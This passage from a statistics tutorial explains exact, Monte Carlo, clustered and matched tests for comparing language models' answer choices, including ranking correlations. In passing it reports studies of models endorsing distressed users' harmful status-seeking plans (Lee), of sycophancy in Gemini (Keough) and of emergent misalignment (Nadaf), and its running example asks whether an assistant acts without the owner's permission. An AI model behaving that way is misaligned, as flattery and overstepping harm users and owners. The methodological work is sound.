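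Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, favor unconditional tests because these tests keep the false positive rate within the chosen level and generally have more power than Fisher's test in small and moderate samples. Computing them was once laborious, but software now does it. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, compared five tests and found that Yates's correction was always inferior to Fisher's test. They also considered Fisher's test so conservative that researchers should look for alternatives.

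One alternative is the mid-P-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It would be 0.024 for the ten answers. Agresti calls it a sensible compromise, though it doesn't guarantee that the false positive rate stays below the chosen level.

The unconditional test suits most comparisons of models because the researcher fixes only the number of answers, but it has more power only in larger samples than this one. With five answers per model, the unconditional test, the mid-P-value and Fisher's test give significant results for exactly the same tables. Researchers should choose a test before seeing the data, because the p-values here range from 0.0098 to 0.053 and they could otherwise pick the test that gives the result they want.

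### Exact and simulated tests for larger tables

The Fisher-Freeman-Halton test extends Fisher's test to tables with more rows or columns. Suppose two models answer six times each and choose among three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The totals and the chi-square statistic match those of a medical example in Kroonenberg and Verbeek's article. The statistic is exactly 6.00 with 2 degrees of freedom, and the chi-square curve gives p = 0.0498, which is just significant at the 5% level.

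The exact calculation starts from the 924 ways to divide the 12 answers into two groups of six, which produce 16 different tables. The researcher counts how many of these ways lead to each table. The Fisher-Freeman-Halton test adds up the counts for all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. The total is 74, so p = 74/924 = 0.080. Kroonenberg and Verbeek instead add up the counts for all tables with a χ² at least as large as the observed value, which gives 114 ways and p = 0.12. The two exact tests give different p-values because they define "extreme" differently, but neither p-value is significant, unlike the one from the curve.

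The number of possible tables grows quickly. Agresti notes that a table with four rows and four columns can have over 40,000 alternatives with the same totals if it contains 20 observations, and about 7 billion if it contains 100. Special algorithms can handle many such cases. Otherwise, a researcher can estimate the exact p-value from a random sample of tables, which is called a Monte Carlo test:

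1. List every answer with the model that gave it, and calculate χ² for the observed table.
2. Shuffle the model labels among the answers. This keeps all the row and column totals the same.
3. Calculate χ² for the shuffled table.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example *B* = 9,999, and count the number *b* of shuffles in which χ² is at least as large as the observed value.
5. Calculate *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

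The added 1 stands for the observed table, which is one of the arrangements the null hypothesis allows. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle reached the observed value, even though the observed result was possible. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

If 1,233 of 9,999 shuffles of the 12 answers gave a χ² of at least 6.00, the p-value would be 1,234/10,000 = 0.123. Another run would typically give a p-value within about 0.003 of the exact one. Of the 114 ways that count as extreme, 112 have a χ² of exactly 6.00, so a program that counts only larger values, or misses ties because of rounding errors, could report a p-value near 0.002 instead of 0.12. Treating values within a tiny margin of the observed statistic as equal to it prevents this error.

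Exact and Monte Carlo tests replace the curve but still assume independent answers.

### Empty columns and merged options

If no model chooses an option, its expected counts are all zero and the formula for χ² would require division by zero. The researcher should leave the option's column out of the test but still report that it was chosen in 0 of, say, 150 answers. The degrees of freedom must exclude it too. In the main example, mistakenly counting an unused fourth option would raise the degrees of freedom from 4 to 6 and the p-value from 0.043 to 0.13.

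Merging a rare option with another raises the expected counts, but the choice of merger can determine the result. The main example doesn't need any merging, so it shows the effect of the choice alone:

| Options merged | What the test then compares | χ² (2 degrees of freedom) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three options (4 degrees of freedom) | 9.87 | 0.043 |
| 2 and 3 | Whether the model tells the supplier | 8.44 | 0.015 |
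| 1 and 2 | Whether the model pays as billed | 3.96 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | Whether the model asks the owner | 3.12 | 0.21 |

A researcher who tries every merger and reports the smallest p-value will find false differences too often. Researchers should decide which options to merge before they see the data, based on what the options mean. Merging options 2 and 3 makes sense if the question is whether the assistant tells the supplier about the error. If the question is whether the assistant acts without permission, that merger removes the distinction being tested, because it combines asking the owner with paying the bill. An exact or Monte Carlo test on the full table makes merging unnecessary.

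### Zero cells and odds ratios

Some researchers describe a difference between two models with an odds ratio. The odds of an option are the number of times a model chose it divided by the number of times it did not, and the odds ratio divides one model's odds by the other's. For the ten answers, the odds ratio is (5/0)/(1/4), which is infinite. The usual large-sample confidence interval depends on the sum of one divided by each cell count, so a zero count makes it cover every possible value.

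Agresti points out that a one-sided bound is more appropriate in this situation. The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio, based on the same probabilities as Fisher's test, has a lower limit of about 1.02 and no upper limit. Model A appears to have higher odds of choosing option 1, but we can tell almost nothing from these data about how much higher.

A common fix is to add 0.5 to every cell, which gives an odds ratio of 33 and an approximate interval from 1.06 to about 1,020. Adding 1 instead gives an odds ratio of 15. Because the estimate depends so much on an arbitrary addition, it deserves little weight, and the plain shares, 5 of 5 and 1 of 5, are more informative.

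### What does 0 out of 50 show?

A model that never chose an option in 50 answers may still choose it sometimes. If its true probability of choosing the option is *p*, the chance of never choosing it in 50 independent answers is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on *p*. The shortcut 3/*n* gives 6%. A model with a 1% chance of choosing the option in each answer has about a 61% chance of never choosing it in 50 answers. With only five answers, the upper bound is 45%, which rules out very little.

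The same caution applies when comparing two models. If one model chose an option 0 times in 50, the difference is significant under Fisher's test only if the other chose it at least six times in 50 (p = 0.027). Five choices give p = 0.056. With Pearson's test, four choices would be enough (p = 0.041), but the expected count for the option would then be only 2 for each model.

### Intervals for small samples

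The earlier approximate confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works for small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

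The approximate intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also performed poorly. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true rate about as often as intended.

Wilson's interval contains every true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true share instead of the observed share. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

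(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which all shares from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After *s* choices in *n* answers, the distribution of plausible shares is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. The differences are plain in the table of ten answers:

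| 95% interval | Model A, 5 of 5 | Model B, 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approximation | 100% to 100% | −15% to 55% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 4% to 62% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 54% to 99.6% | 4% to 64% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 48% to 100% | 0.5% to 72% |

The usual approximation gives an interval with no uncertainty for Model A's share and one that includes negative values for Model B's. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in intervals for a real 20-question test of tool use.

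To compare two models, they recommend drawing many random values from each model's beta distribution and calculating the difference or the odds ratio for each pair. This works even when a cell is zero. It also gives the probability that one model's true share is higher than the other's, which is 99.2% for Models A and B. That probability depends on the uniform prior and is not one minus a p-value. For several options, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta distribution, with the counts plus one as its parameters.

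The main simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual approximation and often did better. An interval can also have good coverage on average but poor coverage at some rates near 0 or 1. Agresti reports that the Wilson interval's coverage falls to about 84% in narrow regions there, even in large samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore safer for an option that a model almost never chooses.

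### Choosing a method

Before collecting answers, the researcher should decide which options to merge, if any, and which test to use. After dropping options that no model chose, the choice depends mainly on the size of the table:

- **Two models and two options:** use an unconditional exact test, or Fisher's test if the software does not offer one. Pearson's test is adequate when every expected count is at least 15.
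- **Two models and three options, or three models and two options:** use an exact test, since Cochran's rule is least reliable here.
- **Larger tables:** use the chi-square test if at least 80% of the expected counts are 5 or more and none is below 1. Otherwise, use an exact test or a Monte Carlo test with at least 9,999 shuffles.
- **A single model's share:** report a Wilson or Bayesian interval, and give an exact upper bound for an option that the model never chose.

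## Are repeated answers to the same prompt independent?

All the tests so far assume that answers are independent, meaning that once we know a model's probabilities, one answer does not help us predict the next. Repeats of a single prompt can meet this condition, but they are evidence only about that prompt. If a researcher wants to know how a model handles underbilled invoices in general, a thousand repeats of one prompt still test only one wording.

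*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which GPT models appeared to favor saving more lives and to value humans over animals. Many of these preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Repeating the original prompt more times would have made the estimates more precise without revealing that many of them depended on the labels.

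*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single answer, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing a researcher samples or manipulates independently. In a study of different wordings, the experimental unit is the prompt. Pseudoreplication is the error of analyzing answers as if each were a separate experimental unit.

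### When do repeats depend on each other?

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not always independent. If a researcher asks the same question 50 times in a single chat, the earlier answers become part of the model's input and can affect the later ones. Answers can also depend on the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. If the software is otherwise deterministic, running the prompt 50 times with the same seed produces the same answer each time.

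Sharing a seed across different prompts causes a less obvious kind of dependence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small open models answer sets of test questions many times, with each pass through a set producing one answer to every question. A model's knowledge does not change between passes, so if it tends to get certain questions right in the same passes and wrong in the others, something in the procedure must be the cause.

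Ali detected no pattern of this kind in 12 runs that used a separate seed for each answer. The pattern did appear in a run where all the questions in a pass shared a seed, because the same random numbers pushed many answers toward the same letter. Dependence also appeared in two runs that put the same five solved examples before every question in a pass and changed the examples between passes. Llama-3-8B copied the letters of the examples' answers. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its passes agreed more with each other when they shared an example.

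The test could miss dependence among a few questions. In simulations with only nine related questions, it detected the dependence at most a quarter of the time. Ali also studied correct and incorrect answers from models with no more than 8 billion parameters, rather than preferences. But the shared random numbers would affect any choice between lettered options, and giving each answer its own seed, as Ali recommends, takes almost no extra effort.

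### Three prompts and 900 sessions

*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) shows how strong the evidence about a single prompt can be. Lee presented three vignettes (scripted situations) to three models in 100 separate sessions each. In every vignette, a distressed user feels looked down on and asks for help with something that might raise their status: a designer bag, a famous partner, or weight loss with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee recorded whether each reply endorsed this solution or gave advice that kept it open, even if the reply also discouraged it.

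| Replies that supported the solution, out of 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 | χ² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer bag | 0 | 74 | 98 | 213.34 | 0.843 |
| Famous partner | 0 | 100 | 98 | 291.27 | 0.985 |
| Weight loss and surgery | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300.00 | 1.000 |

The last χ² is the largest possible for 300 answers and two outcomes, and its p-value is below 10⁻⁶⁵. If the sessions were independent, we could be 95% confident that Claude would support the solution in no more than about 3% of further sessions with that vignette under the same conditions. The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 97% on the support rate for GPT and for Grok.

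However, Lee set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 the model should always take the most probable next piece of text. Some variation remains because of how providers run their models, which is why GPT's replies about the bag still differed. For the weight-loss vignette, each model's outcome was the same in every session, so the sessions may have been nearly copies of one another. One session from each model would have shown the same pattern, with a χ² of 3 instead of 300.

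A temperature of 0 can also exaggerate differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation, because this changes the behavior under study. Suppose three models choose an option with probabilities of 40%, 60% and 60% at their usual temperature, which gives a V of 0.19. If the answer is a single letter, a temperature of 0 changes these probabilities to 0%, 100% and 100%. V becomes 1, but that value describes the models only at a temperature of 0. The effect would be less automatic for Lee's replies, which were long.

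Claude supported the user's solution less often than GPT in all three vignettes. We can use a sign test to check whether this would hold for other vignettes of the same kind. The test counts only the direction of the difference in each vignette. If either direction were equally likely, the chance that all three would agree is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give with three vignettes, however many sessions each one has. Six vignettes with differences all in the same direction would give p = 0.03.

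Even the sign test overstates the evidence here, because it assumes that the vignettes are independent. All three begin with the same two messages, and Lee wrote them to provoke the same conflict between protecting users and helping them.

Grok supported buying the bag more often than GPT did (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷), but it supported searching for a famous partner slightly less often, and the two models tied on the third vignette. The data are strong evidence of a difference on the bag prompt, but they don't consistently show which model is more supportive in general. Lee concludes that Claude has a "categorically distinct response policy". Claude's record of 0 in 300 across three different requests makes that plausible, but the p-values apply only to the three vignettes.

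### The design effect

When a study has more prompts, a researcher can estimate how much information is lost through clustering. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, such as a model's share for one option:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers in each cluster and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. If *ρ* is 0, the prompt makes no difference to the answer and the design effect is 1. If *ρ* is 1, all the answers to a prompt agree, so together they provide only as much information as one answer, and the design effect is *m*. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate.

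Suppose the 50 answers from each model in the main example came from ten prompts with five repeats each, and *ρ* was 0.25. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so each model's 50 answers would carry as much information as 25 independent answers. Dividing the chi-square statistic by 2 reduces it from 9.87 to 4.93 and raises the p-value from 0.043 to about 0.29. This correction doesn't change the models' shares or Cramér's V.

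More repeats would not help much. With 50 repeats of each prompt, the researcher would have 500 answers per model, but the design effect would be 13.25 and the effective sample size about 38. The effective sample size could never exceed 40, the number of prompts divided by *ρ*, however many repeats were added. Fifty prompts with one answer each would give an effective sample size of 50.

Miller reaches the same conclusion by splitting the variance of an average score into variation between questions and random variation in the answers to each question. Repeating a prompt reduces only the random variation. In an example where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third. Sampling four reduces it by half, and no number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds.

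A low correlation between responses to the same prompt can still matter when each prompt has many responses. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to please or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. A judge model scored 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The intraclass correlation by prompt was only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses because it went to every version under three sets of instructions. The design effect was therefore 5.15, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716. Keough acknowledges that the published standard errors, which treat the responses as independent, are too small by a factor of about 2.3.

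The clusters in that study also differed in size. The dataset includes 433 extra responses, apparently because Keough reran failed batches, and 87 combinations of prompt, model and instructions appear five times, which gives them five times the usual weight in the averages. Keough repeated the main calculations with one response per combination and found little change. Researchers can avoid this unequal weighting by averaging the repeats for each prompt before they combine prompts.

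### Why simple division can overcorrect

The calculation for the main example treats each model as having its own ten prompts, but researchers usually give every model the same prompts, which is a matched design. Some wordings may make all the models more likely to tell the supplier about the error, which would raise their shares together but have little effect on the differences between them. Dividing by the design effect makes the test more conservative to account for this shared variation, even though it mostly cancels out when the models are compared.

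The next table divides Model A's 30 choices of option 1 and Model B's 20 among ten prompts. This breakdown is invented too.

| Choices of option 1, out of 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 10 |

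If all the answers were independent, the 20-point gap between the models would have a standard error of 9.8 percentage points. But answers to the same prompt are correlated, with an estimated intraclass correlation of about 0.24 for each model, and allowing for this in each model separately raises the standard error to 14.0 points. Both models chose option 1 often on prompts 1 and 2 and rarely on prompt 10, and this shared variation cancels when we take the difference between the models on each prompt. The standard error calculated from those ten differences is only 8.9 points.

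The correction for a matched comparison therefore needs a second correlation, *ρ*′, between answers from two different models to the same prompt. If the correlations are the same for all models and options, the variance of a difference between models changes by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* − *m* × *ρ*′

The last term removes the variation that the models share. For the full table of three models and three options, with *ρ* = 0.25 and five repeats per prompt, the possibilities include the following:

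| Correlation between models, *ρ*′ | Factor | Adjusted χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.93 | 0.29 |
| 0.125 | 1.375 | 7.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.15 | 0.011 |

In the first row, a wording that favors an option for one model does not tend to favor it for the others, so simple division is correct. In the last row, a change of wording affects all the models equally, and the ordinary chi-square test understates the evidence. The same table of counts can give a p-value of 0.011 or 0.29, so researchers need to log which prompt produced each answer.

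On Keough's data, a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking all the responses together, gave a statistic of 293.57 for the three generations of Gemini. Dividing this by the overall design effect would leave about 57. Keough instead ran a Friedman test, which ranks the generations within each of the 350 prompts, and got a statistic of 243.49. Accounting for the prompts therefore reduced the evidence much less than dividing by the design effect would suggest.

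### Corrections and resampling

**The Rao-Scott correction** estimates design effects from the data and divides the chi-square statistic by their average. J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed it in the 1980s for surveys that sample people in groups. A more detailed version also adjusts the degrees of freedom, which helps when clustering is stronger for some options than for others. Survey software can allow for matching if the researcher enters the prompt as the cluster and analyzes all the models together, but not if each combination of model and prompt is a separate cluster. With only ten prompts, the estimated design effects may be unreliable.

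**Clustered standard errors** are useful for an average or for the gap between two models. Miller brought this method from the social sciences to tests of language models in 2024. For *n* scores, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

where SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different answers in the same cluster. A choice of an option can have a score of 1 and any other choice a score of 0. If answers in the same cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test, RACE-H.

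For a matched comparison, the researcher applies this method to the differences between the models. The 8.9 points in the example were calculated this way, with a small adjustment for having only ten prompts. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give a 95% interval for the gap from about 2 to 38 points, but it is too small for ten clusters. Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.26, which widens the interval to between just below 0 and about 40 points. Lin also warns against relying on ordinary clustered errors when there are few clusters, and notes that no single minimum number works for every study.

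**The cluster bootstrap** resamples whole prompts. The researcher draws ten prompts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all the models' answers to each. The researcher then calculates the gap, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Resampling individual answers would break up the clusters and usually make the interval for a single model's share too narrow. Resampling whole prompts still tends to understate uncertainty when there are few prompts. In the example, the bootstrap standard error would be about 8.5 points.

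### Permutation within prompts

The Monte Carlo test in the previous section shuffled model labels among all the answers. With several prompts, an answer to a prompt that favors option 1 can end up in a model's row for a prompt that does not. The labels should therefore stay within their prompts, and there are two ways to shuffle them.

One method shuffles individual answers between the models within each prompt. Its null hypothesis is that the models have the same answer probabilities as each other on every prompt in the study. For Models A and B in the breakdown above, the exact p-value for option 1 is 0.042.

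The other method keeps each model's five answers to a prompt together and swaps whole sets between the models. It treats the prompts as the units, so it suits conclusions about a wider range of prompts. For the same data, 46 of the 512 ways to assign signs to the nine nonzero differences give a total gap of at least 10 in either direction, so p = 0.090. This result is weaker because the test has only ten prompts, and prompts 3 and 5 account for much of the gap.

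With *J* prompts and two models, the smallest possible p-value from swapping whole sets of answers is 2/2ᴶ, which is 0.25 for three prompts and 0.002 for ten. Testing all three models in Lee's study together allows more arrangements. The sets of answers to each vignette can be assigned to the models in six ways, which gives 216 arrangements across the three vignettes. The χ² for the combined table is at least as large as the observed value in 24 of these, so the p-value is 0.11, even though the separate tests have p-values below 10⁻⁴⁶.

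Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies why training on narrow bad advice can make a model behave badly elsewhere, and treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. The main comparisons include 50 answers to each of eight questions, but Nadaf does not count the 50 answers to each question as independent evidence. Nadaf uses permutation tests or randomly reverses the sign of each prompt's difference, and reports results for both prompts and smaller units where the conclusions depend on the unit.

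In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. There were 200 pairs of each type, and each model saw every pair in both orders with 50 different questions. This produced 20,000 choices per model for each type, but the researchers counted each pair only once in their significance tests. The pairs still overlapped, because each item appeared in two of them.

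Blumer and colleagues also shuffled the ranking of the items 25,000 times and calculated how often items with a particular feature would win if the model's preferences had nothing to do with that feature. In three random rankings that they report, the larger number won 41% to 55% of comparisons, whereas the five language models chose it 70% to 79% of the time. This test can show that a model favors larger numbers, but it does not compare models, because it never swaps labels between them.

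### Tests for one answer per prompt

The researcher can avoid repeated answers by having each model answer each prompt once, and then use a matched test. Suppose Models A and B each answer the same 50 prompts, with the same totals as in the main example. The next table shows how many prompts received each combination of answers.

| | B: option 1 | B: option 2 | B: option 3 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
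| A: option 1 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| A: option 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| A: option 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total for B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

**McNemar's test** compares two models on two outcomes, such as whether they tell the supplier. It ignores prompts on which both models do so or neither does. Model A alone chose option 1 on *b* = 12 prompts, and Model B alone chose it on *c* = 2. If the models choose option 1 equally often, these numbers should be about the same. The statistic is

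χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 10² / 14 = 7.14

With one degree of freedom, p = 0.008. An exact version of the test treats the 14 disagreements as fair coin tosses and gives p = 0.013. The ordinary chi-square test, which ignores the pairing, gives a statistic of only 4.00 and p = 0.046.

**The Stuart-Maxwell test** extends this comparison to three or more options. It starts from the differences between the models' totals, here 10, −8 and −2. The last difference follows from the others, so the calculation uses only the first two. For each option, the estimated variance of the difference is the number of prompts on which exactly one model chose it, which is 14 for both option 1 and option 2. The covariance is minus the number of prompts on which one model chose option 1 and the other chose option 2, or −10. With *d* for the differences, *v* for the two variances and *c* for the covariance,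 the statistic is

χ² = (*d*₁²*v*₂ − 2*d*₁*d*₂*c* + *d*₂²*v*₁) / (*v*₁*v*₂ − *c*²) = (1,400 − 1,600 + 896) / 96 = 7.25

It has two degrees of freedom and p = 0.027. The ordinary test on the same totals gives 4.22 and p = 0.12.

**Cochran's Q** compares three or more models on two outcomes. For *k* models, let *G* be the number of prompts on which a given model chose the option, and *L* the number of models that chose it on a given prompt. The statistic is

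*Q* = (*k* − 1) × (*k* Σ*G*² − (Σ*G*)²) / (*k* Σ*L* − Σ*L*²)

In the main example, the three models chose option 1 in 30, 20 and 16 answers. Suppose all three chose it on 12 prompts, exactly two did on 10, exactly one did on 10 and none did on 18. Then *Q* = 2 × 312 / 40 = 15.6, with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.0004. The ordinary chi-square test gave 8.44 and p = 0.015 for the same totals.

These matched tests treat the prompts as independent. If the 50 prompts are five wordings of each of ten scenarios, and the researcher wants to generalize to new scenarios, the prompts are clustered by scenario and only the ten scenarios count as independent units. The researcher can then calculate the difference between the models for each scenario and use a permutation test that, for each scenario, either swaps all of the two models' answers or swaps none.

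## What does Spearman correlation say about two models' preferences?

The matched tests compare how often two models choose each option. A researcher may instead want to know whether the models rank the options in the same order, even if one has much stronger preferences than the other. The usual measure of this agreement is Spearman's rho (ρ), which the English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904.

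The researcher replaces each model's counts with ranks and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the ranks of item *i* for the two models, and *ā* and *b̄* are the average ranks, then

ρ = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²)

Items with equal counts share the average of the ranks they would have occupied. The main example has these ranks:

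| Rank | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Model C | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The average rank is 2, so Model A's deviations from it are −1, 0 and 1, and Model B's are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1.5, and the squared deviations add up to 2 for Model A and 1.5 for Model B, so ρ = 1.5/√(2 × 1.5) = 0.87. The same calculation gives 0 for Models A and C and 0.50 for Models B and C.

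Many textbooks print a shortcut, in which *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a benchmark that uses Spearman's correlation, gives the full formula and restricts the shortcut formula to data without ties. In the main example, the shortcut gives 0.88, 0.13 and 0.63, all of which are too high. The error is far larger when models never choose most of the options. Suppose one model always chooses the first of ten options and another always chooses the second, so each has nine options tied at zero. The shortcut gives 0.70, which looks like strong agreement, but the correct value is −0.11.

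Ties on this scale occur in practice. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to choose one of 300 airports as a destination, it named Chicago O'Hare every time at a temperature of 0.2. A ranking of those answers would have one airport in first place and 299 tied for second. If a model chooses every option equally often, ρ is undefined because all the ranks are tied and the formula divides by zero.

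### What is being ranked?

To interpret a Spearman correlation between two models' preferences, the reader needs to know which items were ranked. They may be the options in one scenario, ordered by how often each model chose them, or a set of scenarios, ordered by how often each model chose a particular option in them. They may also be outcomes such as values or brands, ordered by how often each model preferred them to the alternatives.

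The previous section divided Model A's and Model B's choices of option 1, telling the supplier, among ten prompts. Ranking the prompts by those counts gives a ρ of 0.57, whereas ranking the three options gave 0.87, although both figures come from the same answers. ρ is 0.87 for the options because telling the supplier was each model's most common choice, or tied for it, and paying the bill was the least common. The 0.57 means that wordings that made Model A more likely to tell the supplier tended to have the same effect on Model B.

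The sample size for ρ is the number of ranked items, so it is three for the options and ten for the prompts. The 50 answers from each model make the ranks more accurate but do not add items. *The failure of the law of brevity in two New World primates* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández, 2012) describes the same limit in research on whether animals use short calls more often than long ones. Other researchers had found no such pattern in golden-backed uakaris, a kind of monkey, but their data covered only seven types of call. More recordings would give a better estimate of how often the monkeys use each type, but would not increase the number of types in their repertoire.

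Some studies instead report Kendall's tau (τ), which is the share of item pairs that the two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two models' rankings of five items differ only in the order of two neighboring items, the models agree on nine of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.8. Spearman's ρ for the same rankings is 0.9. Tau is easier to interpret, but a τ from one study is not directly comparable with a ρ from another.

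### Counting the possible orders

The usual null hypothesis is that the two rankings are unrelated, so every order of the second model's items is equally likely, whatever the first model's order. With *n* items and no ties, there are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). The exact two-sided p-value is the share of these orders that give a ρ at least as far from zero as the observed ρ.

There are *n*! possible orders of *n* items. One matches the first model's ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/*n*!. With four items, even perfect agreement gives p = 2/24 = 0.083. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández derive this limit and conclude that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs at least five items. With the three options in the main example, the p-value cannot fall below 0.33, however many answers the researcher collects.

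With five items, perfect agreement gives p = 2/120 = 0.017. A ρ of 0.9 means that two neighboring items are swapped, which can happen in four ways. With the perfect match, that makes five orders with ρ of at least 0.9. Reversing them gives five more with ρ of −0.9 or lower, so p = 10/120 = 0.083.

Most software offers a quicker approximation, which converts ρ to

*t* = ρ × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

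and compares it with Student's t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For five items and a ρ of 0.9, this gives p = 0.037, so a result that is not significant appears to be significant. The next table makes the same comparison for other numbers of items.

| Ranked items | Possible orders | Smallest exact p | ρ after one swap of neighbors | Exact p for that ρ | p from the t approximation |
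|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.800 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 0.900 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0028 | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.0048 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0004 | 0.964 | 0.0028 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.988 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The t approximation is least accurate for correlations near 1 or −1, and it is easy to use by accident. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández report ρ = −0.886 for six calls of common marmosets, with p = 0.019, which is the value from the t distribution. Counting orderings, the method their appendix describes, gives p = 24/720 = 0.033. The result is still significant at the 0.05 level, but they chose those six calls after looking at the data.

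*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), a set of lecture notes, recommends the large-sample test only for 30 items or more. For fewer items, a computer can count how many of the possible orders give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) did this for up to nine items and drew 10,000 random orders for longer lists. The same method works with ties if the program keeps the tied ranks when it shuffles.

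A researcher who predicted before seeing the data that two models would agree can use a one-sided test, which halves the smallest possible p-value. With four items, that minimum is 1/24, or 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández recommend one-sided tests for small repertoires because their hypothesis also predicts a direction.

### An audit of brand recommendations

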